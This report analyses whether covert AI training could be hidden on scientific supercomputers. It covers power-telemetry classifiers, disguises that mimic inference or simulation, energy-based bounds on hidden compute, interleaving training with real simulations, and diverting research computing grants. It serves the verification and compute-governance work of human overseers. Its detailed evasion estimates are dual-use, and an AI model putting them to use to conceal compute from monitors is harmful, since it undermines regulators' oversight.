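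Gargiulo and Kulp found that one disguise reduced training speed by 28%, which turns a 30-day run into 42 days, and it never escaped detection. Another disguise did escape detection, but it reduced speed by 34% to 69%, depending on the model. A 69% loss turns a 30-day run into about 98 days. When Gargiulo and Kulp added a separate check for the dip in current during a weight update, they caught this disguise at least 98% of the time too. The check produced some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to calibrate it.

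Disguises can also leave signs outside the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari put a power meter on the wall plug of one desktop computer. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its GPU's telemetry showed. With some disguises the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because the computer's main processor was working hard to manage the deception. The GPU's telemetry did not show this extra work.

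The losses of 28% to 69% come from disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp designed to look like inference, so they do not measure what would be lost by making training look like simulation. Training shares the forward pass with inference but has less in common with a simulation, so imitating a simulation closely might well cause larger losses. However, a close imitation is necessary only against a signature check, not against a classifier.

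### What stood in for science

| Study | Work other than training | Scientific part |
|---|---|---|
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Modelled inference and a few other modelled loads | None |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 352 inference runs and 185 others | 65 runs, such as Fourier transforms and n-body simulations |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 170 inference recordings and 250 non-AI recordings | Isolated operations, such as Fourier transforms and sparse matrix products |

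Rahman and Tajdari included some genuine science, but it was less than 5% of their runs. These were n-body simulations, which calculate how particles such as stars move under each other's gravity. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI recordings were of an idle chip and 24 kernels, small programs that each do one operation on a GPU. Each kernel ran alone in a loop. Several, including the Fourier transforms, are building blocks of real simulations.

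A production simulation code is more varied, and its power draw depends on the order and length of every stage, from calculating forces to exchanging data and saving results. A classifier could correctly label each of the kernels as non-AI work and still misclassify the whole program.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training work, and science made up about 12% of the non-training runs. If every run counted equally, the false alarm rate on science could have been anywhere from zero to about 25%, reaching the upper figure only if every false alarm fell on a scientific run. The true rate is probably well below 25%, but the share of jobs wrongly flagged on a research machine could still differ from 3%.

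There is also evidence that these classifiers can fail badly on unfamiliar work. Kimpson applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to recordings of a small language model. One flagged every recording of the model reading prompts as training, although reading prompts is inference. The other flagged only 2.4% of those recordings, but it missed all the training in a run that shared the chip with inference. Kimpson used slower readings and different filtering, which may explain part of the failure. But a verifier could not have predicted either result from the classifiers alone, and a climate model is surely less like the work they were developed on than a language model reading a prompt is.

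Fitting a classifier to examples from the chip it will monitor seems to help a lot. Kimpson fitted one to recordings from a single chip, including some of non-AI work, and it raised no alarms in nearly an hour of further non-AI work on that chip. A verifier could collect examples of a research machine's main simulation codes, but would have to make sure that nobody was training a model at the time.

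Other researchers have distinguished machine learning from other computing when nobody was disguising it. Rahman and Tajdari cite two examples, by Tang and colleagues (2022) and Weakley and colleagues (2025). Kimpson notes that power readings can identify programs on supercomputers, but in studies that assumed honest operators. There appears to be no published test that compares disguised training with production simulation codes, which would directly test whether training can pass as scientific simulation.

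### How production codes behave

The closest substitute is *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to predict programs' responses when a supercomputer limits the speed of its chips. It did not address verification. The researchers ran established scientific programs and neural-network training on the same kind of AMD chip, the MI300X, and recorded its power every one or two milliseconds. They then grouped the programs by the share of time each spent at different power levels.

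The groups mixed science with AI. One included both LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, and the training of an image classifier on a large set of photographs. Another included the training of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and a large run of MILC, which simulates the particles inside atomic nuclei. When Jain and colleagues later added an unfamiliar language model doing inference, its nearest match was MILC.

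This supports the idea that some simulations naturally resemble training, but only by a crude measure. The grouping ignores the order in which power levels occur, so two programs can match even if one changes its power every second and the other every minute. The training classifiers rely heavily on that order. For example, LSMS, a scientific program in the study that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics, uses the GPU only to invert matrices. The GPU is nearly idle most of the time, with bursts above its rated power, and each cycle takes tens of seconds. These swings are deeper than those of a typical training run, but much too slow to resemble training's once-a-second rhythm.

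Problem size also affected how closely a simulation resembled training. A small MILC run drew little power and spent most of its time waiting for memory, while a larger one fell into the same group as Llama 2 training. A verifier who had recorded only the small run might therefore suspect an honest scientist who started a larger one.

Memory use may distinguish many simulations from training more clearly than GPU activity does. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) examines jobs that ran in March 2025 on the GPUs of Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that serves thousands of scientists. The jobs ran VASP, one of Perlmutter's main programs, which calculates how electrons behave in materials. At least 90% of them used more than 82% of the GPU's capacity for work at some point, about as much as training might, but only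 5% used more than about a third of the GPU's memory.

A broader study of Perlmutter's GPU jobs, *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), found a weaker version of the same pattern. Of the jobs that asked for GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, 55% never used more than half of it. The study also classified 81% of jobs as memory-bound, meaning they were limited more by the speed of moving data than by the speed of arithmetic.

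A developer training a large model normally keeps the memory full for weeks, which would look quite different from most jobs on a machine like Perlmutter. An evader could still disguise the training as a scientific program that uses a lot of memory. Memory-bound work is a less reliable sign of science, because Jain and colleagues classed their own Llama 2 training run as memory-intensive. But they shrank that run to fit the machine's time limits, so full-size training may behave differently.

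### Numeric formats are becoming a weaker clue

Training usually uses narrower number formats than traditional simulation, so a verifier could in principle check which arithmetic units on the chip are busy. A power meter cannot show this because, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham explain, it records only the product of the number of operations and the energy each one uses. Rahman and Tajdari used nine telemetry readings, none of which gives the number format, and they suggest adding more detailed Nvidia counters that measure how busy the chip's matrix units are. These units do the matrix multiplication in neural networks and are fastest with narrow formats.

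Scientific computing is also moving towards low-precision number formats. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (Agullo, Anzt and colleagues, 2026), written by some 40 specialists, describes reduced and mixed precision as a central part of how people now design scientific software. It recommends using low precision aggressively, with automatic checks that switch to higher precision when the results can no longer be trusted, an approach it calls "recklessly responsible" computing. Heavy use of low-precision units may therefore come from a scientific simulation designed to save electricity rather than from AI training.

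Chip makers are adding to the pressure by cutting back on 64-bit hardware. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) compare recent chips in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. Nvidia's B200 can do 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second when multiplying matrices, but its successor, the B300, can do only 1.3 trillion. AMD's MI355X reaches 78.6 trillion, while the newer MI455X reaches 5 trillion.

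Scientists who need 64-bit accuracy on such chips can sometimes emulate it, which means building each accurate result from many less accurate operations. One popular method, Ozaki scheme II, uses remainders. Suppose that a chip could handle only very small numbers and had to multiply 17 by 23. It could work with the remainders after division by 7, 8 and 9:

| | Divide by 7 | Divide by 8 | Divide by 9 |
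|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 17 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Remainder of 23 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Remainder of their product | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The chip gets the last row by multiplying the two remainders above it and dividing again. The only number from 0 to 503 with the remainders 6, 7 and 4 is 391, the right answer. The real method first scales the entries of two matrices to whole numbers, then follows the same steps with larger divisors. For full accuracy with 8-bit integers, it needs 15 or 16 divisors, and each requires a complete low-precision matrix multiplication. One 64-bit matrix product therefore becomes about 16 separate 8-bit products, which run on the same units that a developer would use for training.

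For very large matrices, Świrydowicz and colleagues found that emulation was about twice as fast as ordinary 64-bit arithmetic on the MI355X. On Nvidia's GB300, where 64-bit arithmetic is slow, a version using 8-bit floating point was 67 times as fast. For its new Vera Rubin chip, Nvidia quotes 200 trillion emulated 64-bit operations a second in matrix multiplication, compared with 33 trillion without emulation. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes a version that needs no 64-bit arithmetic and notes that chemists have already used the Ozaki method in quantum chemistry. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) uses 4-bit numbers, which are narrower than the formats used in most training.

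So far, though, emulation helps only a minority of scientific programs. It works on large, dense matrix multiplications. Świrydowicz and colleagues examined eleven applications and benchmarks, from fields including molecular dynamics, fluid flow and nuclear reactor physics, and found that ten spend most of their effort on other work. They estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. They have an interest in this conclusion, because they all work for AMD and recommend continued investment in chips with strong 64-bit hardware, such as AMD's forthcoming MI430X. They mention that another researcher, Matsuoka, has argued that 8-bit emulation can replace 64-bit hardware across scientific computing. *You Only Convert Twice* (2026) tries to extend the method to chains of products with small matrices. If such work succeeds, emulation will help a larger share of programs.

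Emulation also makes memory use a weaker sign of training. Multiplying two matrices, each with 40,960 rows and columns, normally takes about 37.5 gigabytes of memory, but the 16-divisor method needs about 120 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte chip can hold. A genuine quantum chemistry calculation could therefore fill the memory while keeping the low-precision matrix units busy, much as a training run does.

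Heavy use of 64-bit arithmetic would still be strong evidence that a job is not large-scale training. Peak 8-bit speed is about 64 times peak 64-bit speed on the MI355X, about 112 times on the B200 and about 7,700 times on the B300, so an evader could hardly train a large model in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. If trustworthy counters showed that a job spent nearly all its time on 64-bit operations, the verifier could clear it of large-scale training without knowing anything else about it. Heavy use of low-precision units would be a reason to look at other evidence, though not a very strong one on a machine where scientists use emulation or learned models.

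Fewer simulations can be cleared in this way if research centres buy chips with little 64-bit hardware. Such chips may also shift the bottleneck in the remaining 64-bit programs from memory to arithmetic. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 program parts, most of them limited by memory on today's MI355X. They project that about 50 would become limited by arithmetic on Vera Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. Simulations that now spend much of their time waiting for memory would then keep their arithmetic units busy almost continuously. Once the chips are in use, the classifiers' developers could test whether this makes the simulations' power draw look more like that of training.

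## Mixing hidden training into a real simulation

An evader who cannot make training look like a simulation can interleave the two, running a real simulation and training on the same chips, either in turns or at the same time. Unlike in mimicry, the declared simulation really happens. It produces genuine results and restart files, and if the verifier reruns part of it, the answers will match. The evader falsely claims that the chips ran nothing else, so the verifier has to work out how much other computation they could have done in addition to the simulation.

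Extra work needs both electricity and chip time. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham use these two needs to derive an upper limit on hidden work. The limit depends only on the total energy a chip uses over some period, not on the pattern of use within it. Training could therefore stay under the limit and still set off a detector that detects rhythmic power use, such as the one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

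### The bound on hidden work

Suppose that the verifier has a trustworthy power meter on one chip and knows how many operations the declared work took. The energy E that the chip used has three parts:

E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E₀

C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, and r_d and r_h are the average energy per operation of each kind. E₀ is the overhead energy the chip would use even if it computed nothing.

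The verifier sees only E. It cannot find C_h by subtraction, because r_d has no fixed value. The energy of an operation depends on the numeric format, the numbers themselves, where the chip stores them and the voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this on an A100 and got values from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. (A picojoule, or pJ, is a trillionth of a joule, so a chip that does a trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each draws one watt for them.)

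To avoid accusing honest operators, the verifier has to accept any total that an honest run could have reached. If honest work costs between r_lo and r_hi per operation, the verifier raises no alarm as long as

E ≤ r_hi C_d + E₀,hi

where E₀,hi is the highest plausible overhead. The room for hidden work is largest when the declared work actually cost only r_lo and the overhead was at its lowest. Combining the two formulas gives

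C_h ≤ [(r_hi − r_lo) C_d + ΔE₀] / r_h

where ΔE₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead, and r_h is now the least that a hidden operation can cost.

The result is easier to read as a share of the chip's capacity. Let C_max be the number of operations the chip could do in the period at its peak speed in the declared format. Then h = C_d / C_max is the share of that capacity taken by declared work, and β = C_h / C_max is the hidden work in units of one machine's worth. The energy limit becomes

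β ≤ s h + b, with s = (r_hi − r_lo) / r_h and b = ΔE₀ / (r_h C_max)

The slope s shows how much room each unit of declared work creates, and b is the room created by uncertainty about the overhead.

Time sets a second limit. The declared work needs at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves 1 − h. If γ is the chip's peak speed in the hidden format divided by its peak speed in the declared format, at most (1 − h) γ of hidden work fits in the remaining time. Both limits apply, so

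β(h) = min[ s h + b, (1 − h) γ ]

As the chip does more declared work, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls. The evader can do the most hidden training where the two limits meet, at h = (γ − b) / (s + γ), if b is smaller than γ.

### A worked case with 16-bit numbers

Suppose that the declared and hidden work both use 16-bit numbers on an A100. The measurements and published speeds are:

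| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation, r_lo to r_hi | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ |
| Least energy per hidden operation, r_h | 0.76 pJ |
| Uncertainty in overhead power | 41.2 watts |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 312 trillion operations a second |
| Speed ratio, γ | 1 |

The slope is s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.76 ≈ 1.43. At peak speed, hidden operations costing 0.76 pJ each would draw about 237 watts, so b = 41.2 / 237 ≈ 0.17. The bound is therefore

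β(h) = min[ 1.43h + 0.17, 1 − h ]

The two limits meet at h ≈ 0.34, where β ≈ 0.66. If declared work takes up 34% of the chip's capacity, the meter cannot rule out that hidden work filled the rest. The limit on hidden work is 0.17 when there is no declared work, and it falls to zero when declared work fills the chip, because no time is left.

Much of the uncertainty about overhead comes from how hard the chip has recently been working. An idle A100 drew 62.9 watts when cold and 96.2 watts just after heavy work, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham widened that range by 5% at each end to allow for meter error. They measured the energy used by hidden work by adding known amounts to ten-second periods and recording how much the total energy rose. In these tests the extra work multiplied zeros, which uses very little energy and computes nothing useful, so the 0.66 is more favorable to the evader than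 a figure measured with real training would be.

### Looser and tighter versions

The bound rises to 1.16 if the hidden work uses 8-bit integers, which the A100 processes twice as fast and for as little as 0.51 pJ per operation. The bound can exceed one because one unit is a machine's full capacity for 16-bit operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham do not consider 8-bit integers a realistic way to train a frontier model from scratch, so 0.66 is more relevant for an A100. Newer chips also support 8-bit floating point, which some developers use for training, and a similar doubling of speed could matter there.

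An evader may not be able to reach the bound on real hardware, because the bound assumes the most favourable value for every uncertain quantity at once. In tests, Kimpson, Baker and Graham got 0.41 of a machine's worth of hidden work past the meter, so the true limit under these conditions lies between 0.41 and 1.16. The hidden operations used about 0.54 pJ each, whereas operations in a layer of a real language model use about five times as much. The test therefore showed that the meter could miss a lot of arithmetic, but not that useful training would fit in the same energy.

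More information makes the bound much tighter. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| What the verifier can rely on | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| The numeric format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work at a known clock speed to measure its energy | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two tested language-model layers | 0.071 |
| The chip stays warm, with its data loaded, throughout | 0.059 |

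The second row depends on knowing the clock speed, because a chip's voltage changes with its clock and affects the energy of every operation. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the work barely helps and the bound stays at about 1. Kimpson, Baker and Graham say that no method of establishing a dishonest operator's clock speed is ready for use. They also assume that the verifier's chips would reproduce the energy per operation to within 0.05 pJ, but they have not measured this across different hardware. The third row is an assumption about the evader that no inspection can confirm.

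The figure of 0.059 of a machine's worth is a fraction of peak speed, and large training runs typically reach only about 30% to 50% of peak. Hidden work at 0.059 of peak could therefore be 12% to 20% of what an ordinary training run would achieve on the same chip, and 0.66 is more than an ordinary run would achieve with the whole chip to itself. If a power meter were the only evidence, it would hardly limit hidden training, and the main constraint would be the time that the real simulation leaves free.

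### When the declared work is a simulation

All the declared work in these measurements was matrix multiplication, which reuses each number many times once it is on the chip. Fetching the numbers from main memory instead of the chip's cache (a small, fast store) changed the energy per operation by only about 4%. Many simulations do just a few operations on each number they fetch. Kimpson, Baker and Graham expect the energy per operation to vary much more in such programs, which would increase s.

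Energy figures from *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model of the energy used by language models, show why. On an A100, a 16-bit matrix operation uses 0.70 pJ, but fetching one byte uses 105 pJ from main memory and 38 pJ from cache. Fetching a byte from main memory thus uses as much energy as 150 operations, or about 180 on an H100, based on figures in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026).

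By these energy figures, a simulation that fetches data at the full memory speed of a 40-gigabyte A100, 1.555 trillion bytes a second, spends about 163 watts on fetching. If the same data came from cache, it would spend about 59 watts. A verifier who couldn't tell which was happening would have to tolerate a difference of 104 watts, enough to run hidden 16-bit operations at 44% of the chip's peak speed. Re-running the simulation or getting a trustworthy count of memory traffic would remove most of this uncertainty.

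Such simulations are common. In *System-Wide Roofline Profiling*, Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues analysed second-by-second readings from more than 135,000 jobs on Perlmutter in July 2024. Memory speed limited the program in 46% of the readings. The most typical 64-bit work did about two operations per byte fetched.

The time limit is also harder to apply to these programs. At two operations per byte, a simulation using all of the A100's memory bandwidth reaches only about 32% of the chip's ordinary 64-bit peak. The formula would treat the other 68% of the period as free, even though the simulation is running the whole time. Training could use some of the idle arithmetic units, but it also needs memory bandwidth, so one or both programs would slow down. There seems to be no published measurement of how much training could run alongside such a simulation.

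Kimpson, Baker and Graham did not measure 64-bit arithmetic, which Austin and colleagues estimate made up about two thirds of the operations on Perlmutter. An older paper, *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), gives some idea of the range of energy per operation. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues ran the same 64-bit matrix multiplication on an A100 with different numbers in the matrices. The chip drew 239 watts when all the entries in each matrix were equal and 398 watts when they were random. Dividing the power by the speed of each run gives about 12 and 21 pJ per operation.

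Putting that range into the formula, with the earlier values for overhead and hidden 16-bit work, gives a worst case of about 8.4, where the unit is now a machine's worth of 64-bit operations. The A100 does 16-bit operations 16 times as fast, so the hidden work is about 0.53 of the chip's 16-bit capacity, somewhat less than the 0.66 in the earlier case. This is a rough estimate that combines results from different chips, and it applies only to simulations that mostly multiply matrices. Świrydowicz and colleagues put the B300's 64-bit speed at a tiny fraction of its 8-bit speed, so a bound stated in 64-bit machines would mean very little on that chip. A verifier should state the limit in the number format that the hidden training would use.

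The verifier also needs to know the number format of the declared simulation. *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026) reports that one part of a clustering program used 17.0 joules in 64-bit and 12.8 joules in 32-bit. An operator who did not have to declare the format could therefore run the simulation in 32-bit and use some of the energy expected for 64-bit on hidden training, although the measurements varied enough that the ranges for the two formats overlapped.

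A simulation may also use energy unevenly. *Node-Level Performance and Energy Characterization of Flagship Science Applications on SuperMUC-NG* (2026) finds that programs use most of their energy in the parts heavy in arithmetic but spend most of their running time in parts that wait for memory or communication. An average over the whole run could hide extra work done during the long, low-power stretches. Comparing each part's energy use with the amount expected for that part would make the extra work harder to hide.

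Real simulations often draw far less power than the hardware allows. The plasma simulation in *Accelerating the Particle-In-Cell code ECsim with OpenACC* (2026) peaked at about 210 watts per A100, and many A100s are rated at 400. If the verifier checked only that a chip stayed under 400 watts, the spare 190 watts could power hidden 16-bit operations at about 80% of peak speed, assuming the lowest energy per operation given above. If the verifier knew that this simulation should draw 210 watts, give or take 5%, the hidden operations could run at only about 4% of peak speed. The amount of training that can be hidden therefore depends mainly on how well the verifier can predict the declared work's power draw, rather than on how much power capacity is unused.

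All these figures are for one chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham offer no bound for a whole facility, where the operator can choose how to spread the declared work over thousands of chips. Ding, Antepara and colleagues, in *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput*, cite an average draw of 3.2 megawatts for a supercomputer installed in 2021. If 3% of that, or 96 kilowatts, went unexplained, it would be enough for 10^24 operations in about three months at 0.76 pJ per operation. At 2.5 pJ, closer to the energy use of the real model layers, it would take about ten months.

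### What a small share of the machine costs

The argument that science gives cover depends on the disguise helping the evader more than it hinders the training. The basic drawback of interleaving is that a run that gets a fraction f of a machine's time takes 1/f times as long, or needs 1/f times as many chips to finish on schedule. For example, 1,600 H100s that could perform 10^24 operations in a week would need five weeks if the training got only 20% of their time. To finish in one week, the evader would need 20% of the time on 8,000 H100s.

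Perlmutter gives a sense of what this means on an actual research machine. According to Austin and colleagues, it has 1,792 nodes with four A100s each, or 7,168 in total. If training ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, it would take:

| Size of run | Whole machine | 20% of it | 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 13 days | 65 days | 8½ months |
| 10^25 operations | 4 months | 1.8 years | 7 years |
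| 10^26 operations | 3½ years | 18 years | 71 years |

An evader with a fifth of Perlmutter could thus pass the strictest proposed treaty threshold, 10^24, in about two months. Reaching the American states' threshold of 10^26 this way would take too long to be practical. But Scher and colleagues estimate that a fifth of a larger, newer machine with 24,000 H100s would reach 10^26 in about seven and a half months.

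The evader may also have to pay for the simulation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^24 operations on H100s would cost about $540,000 if done openly and $2.7 million if the evader rented five times as much chip time. For 10^26 operations, the cost would rise from about $50 million to $260 million. A research centre that wants the simulation anyway would lose only the time the training takes, so its extra cost would be much lower.

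These figures assume that training is as efficient in its small share as it would be alone. If the evader also altered the training to hide its signals, the losses of 28% to 69% that Gargiulo and Kulp measured on a single GPU might also apply. Five weeks would then become 7 to 16 weeks.

A fivefold slowdown gives the verifier about five times as many days to detect the training, so it lowers the evader's overall risk only if the daily chance of detection falls to less than about a fifth of what it was. Interleaving does not guarantee that, since Kimpson detected every scored episode of training that alternated with inference on one H200. A model finished a year late may also be worth much less to a company.

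Interleaving therefore seems feasible for a training run of around 10^24 operations but unattractive to a company that wants a frontier model quickly. A state that already owns a large scientific supercomputer and can wait would have the strongest reason to try it.

### Memory and chips that wait for each other

Training that gets only 20% of the chips' time still needs its usual amount of memory. A model with 70 billion weights needs 1.1 terabytes however slowly it trains, which would fill 28 of Perlmutter's 40-gigabyte chips. If a simulation used a third of each chip's memory, the model would need at least 42 chips, which is still under 1% of the machine. Memory alone would therefore rarely make interleaving impossible on a large machine, but it can make training less efficient.

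Training also has to store the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. When memory is short, the chips can discard these results and calculate them again later. Karfakis and colleagues modelled the training of a 70-billion-weight model on 64 A100s and found that doubling the memory cut the energy per token by 28%, because the chips no longer had to repeat these calculations and could split the model into fewer pieces. Training that shared memory with a simulation would have less of it, and so would use more energy per token. If the simulation filled the memory, the chips would have to copy the AI model's data out and back each time they switched between the two.

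Coordination is probably a bigger problem. The chips exchange gradients at every step, so they all have to wait for the slowest one. Suppose training gets 20% of a chip on average, but the share varies from 10% to 30% between chips because some parts of the simulation are busier. If the training work is split equally, the run goes only as fast as the chips with 10%, so it takes ten times as long as it would on dedicated chips, rather than five.

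The chips must also be free at the same time. If eight chips were each free 20% of the time, independently of one another, all eight would be free together less than three millionths of the time. The evader would therefore have to schedule the turns across the whole group. The simulation's processors also wait for data from their neighbours, so pausing a few chips could hold up the simulation on many others.

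The two programs would also share the network. With 16-bit gradients, each copy of a 70-billion-weight model has 140 gigabytes of gradients to combine at every step, while many simulations send small messages that must arrive quickly. The gradients also pass through each chip's cache and memory, where they can push out data that the simulation was about to use. This would most severely slow memory-limited simulations, which seemed to have the most room for hidden training because their arithmetic units sit idle.

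Gradients travel over a cluster's internal network, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so an observer outside the building would not see this traffic. A verifier would need a tap inside the facility, or could look for a simulation that produces less than it should for its chip time. If training takes 20% of the chip time, the whole job needs 25% more chip time than the simulation alone would need for the same results.

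A complicit operator could schedule when simulation and training run across an entire machine and give training priority on the network. A tenant could coordinate only the chips assigned to its own jobs, and would have to stop and restart training whenever a job reached its time limit.

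## Training on computing time granted for research

A tenant who wants to hide training on a scientific machine needs time on one. Most scientists get it through a research allocation, a grant of computing time for a stated project. Centres usually count this time in node-hours, each of which is one hour on one node, a computer within the machine that often has several GPUs. The scientists usually pay nothing, so diverting part of a grant to training would be much cheaper than renting the same chips.

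### How an allocation works

The US Department of Energy makes its largest grants of computing time through its INCITE programme, which gives out 60% of the time available on the top supercomputers at its Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply. For 2026, INCITE received 143 proposals and gave time to 75 projects, according to OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge facility that runs the supercomputer Frontier. Panels of scientists reviewed the proposals over four months, and each facility assessed whether the projects were technically ready for its machine.

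Applicants have to describe their computing in some detail. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, for awards starting in 2027, asks for a narrative of up to 15 pages and a table of milestones. For each milestone, applicants list the program they will run, the machine, the node-hours, the storage and the dates. They must also name the software libraries they need and show how well their own program runs on many nodes at once. INCITE expects most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each machine.

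Inventing a simulation project just to get chips for training would be hard, because the proposal needs a working program, a credible team and a question that specialists think is worth the computing time. A scientist who already has a grant and diverts part of it to training has much less to fake.

Centres follow a project's progress mainly through reports. An older version of OLCF's *Project Reporting Policy* required quarterly reports and suspended a project's jobs if one was a month late. ALCF, the equivalent facility at Argonne, also has a quarterly reporting policy. When a team applies to renew its grant, experts check whether it has met its milestones, and INCITE looks for a clear link between those milestones and the hours used. A project that used its whole grant for training would have no results to report. A project that diverted only a fifth could more easily explain the shortfall,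 because genuine simulations also crash, run slowly or need repeating.

A second Energy Department programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, will take back some of each project's unused hours in November 2026 and again in March 2027, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025). This should leave less unused computing time for anyone to divert late in a project.

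Europe's nearest equivalent is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. Its largest grants come from a call named Extreme Scale Access. For these too, the centre assesses the proposal technically and outside scientists review it. EuroHPC has separate calls for AI projects.

Undeclared training would break the terms of a typical grant even where no AI law applied. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a group of American research computing centres, allows only work consistent with the goals in the allocation request. OLCF also restricts users to their approved project, and can disable accounts, withdraw computing time or take legal action if they misuse the machine.

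### What the centre can see

The centre's job logs come from the scheduler, the program that decides when each job runs. Copos and Peisert (2020) note in *Catch Me If You Can* that these logs usually identify the work only by the program's name, which may be as uninformative as "a.out", the default name many compilers give a program. Some centres also use the tool XALT to record which executable each job started and which libraries it used. Centres can also collect power data and other telemetry, as Perlmutter's operators did for the studies described earlier.

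A research centre can also inspect its users' code and data, which a cloud company normally cannot do. Heim and colleagues treat a cloud customer's code and data as confidential, and look for ways to check a job without seeing them. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), by contrast, tells its users to expect no privacy. It may monitor anything they do and open any of their files without notice.

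The training data could be the best evidence. A language model with 70 billion weights that trained with 10^24 operations would process about 2.4 trillion tokens, which take up 5 to 10 terabytes in common encodings. That amount wouldn't stand out, because many simulations produce as much and the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) allows each project 50 terabytes for shared temporary files. The contents would be more suspicious, since a scientist would struggle to explain why a protein simulation needed terabytes of web pages.

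OLCF's policy allows such checks but doesn't require staff to compare every job with its proposal. Copos and Peisert give two reasons a centre might not do so routinely. Analysing a program's source code gives incomplete answers, and monitoring the program closely while it runs slows it down.

A machine-learning library in a simulation project would not show whether the project was hiding AI training either, because many projects openly combine simulation with machine learning. One 2026 project in INCITE's fact sheets (2026) has 600,000 node-hours on Frontier to run more than a million simulations of plasma turbulence and train a neural network on the results. Another, with 1.3 million node-hours on Argonne's Aurora, will use quantum simulations of RNA to train a model for drug discovery. INCITE also gave a project a million Aurora node-hours to build "multi-modal foundation models for materials",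 according to OLCF.

These awards also reduce the motive to lie, because a scientist who wants to train a scientific model can apply to do so. The disguise is more useful to someone whose model would trigger a legal duty, or who could not persuade reviewers that the work was scientific.

### How much training a grant could cover

One of the 2026 awards gives Rommie Amaro of the University of California, San Diego, 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier to simulate the surface of HIV. Nothing about the project is suspicious, but its size makes it a useful example. Each Frontier node has four AMD MI250X GPUs, with a combined peak of about 1.53 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If training reached 40% of that peak, as assumed earlier for Perlmutter, the whole award would provide

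1,228,800 × 3,600 × 1.53 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10^24 operations

This is about four fifths of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A run on 1,000 nodes would use up the award in 51 days. At 20% of peak, which might be more realistic for a tenant with little experience of the machine, the total would be 1.4 × 10^24 operations.

The same calculation gives the node-hours needed to reach each threshold:

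| Operations | Rules that use this threshold | Frontier node-hours at 40% of peak | Compared with the HIV award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 4,500 | 0.4% |
| 10^23 | The same treaty's ban on further training of existing models; the EU's indicative figure for general-purpose models | 45,000 | 4% |
| 10^24 | The same treaty's ban on new training | 450,000 | 37% |
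| 10^25 | The EU's threshold for systemic risk; bans or licences in three other proposals | 4.5 million | 3.7 awards |
| 10^26 | California, New York and Illinois | 45 million | 37 awards |

Research grants therefore matter most under strict treaties. At 40% of peak performance, even a 500,000 node-hour award on Frontier would provide more than 10^24 FLOP. A tenant who diverted a fifth of the HIV award would reach 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft treaty bans new training but well above its limit for further training of an existing model.

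A user of Frontier could not reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in the three state laws, because a run that large would take more than half of the machine's capacity for a year.

A large grant of computing time might be enough to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Andreas Kronfeld of Fermilab leads a particle physics project with 2 million node-hours on Aurora and another million on Frontier. Each Aurora node has six Intel GPUs, each with a nominal peak of about 839 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the Aurora time alone could pass 10^25 if training reached about 28% of peak. That might be difficult because developers have written and tuned much of the usual training software for Nvidia chips. The project runs lattice QCD calculations, as does the program MILC, and Jain and colleagues found that a large MILC run had a similar spread of power levels to Llama 2 training.

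Small grants could also be enough to cross a reporting threshold if rules set lower ones for specialised models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) points out that the rescinded US Executive Order 14110 had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Under a similar rule today, 45,000 Frontier node-hours would be enough to trigger a reporting duty, and a biology project would have an innocent reason to keep genetic data on the machine.

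### Tenants who mined cryptocurrency

People have already misused research computers to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing long calculations to earn digital coins. In the best-documented American case, a researcher with legitimate access mined bitcoin at two supercomputing centres that the National Science Foundation (NSF) helps fund. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) describes how the centres caught him. One noticed unusual weekend activity on his account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. Staff suspected that someone had stolen his login, but he told them the computing was part of his research.

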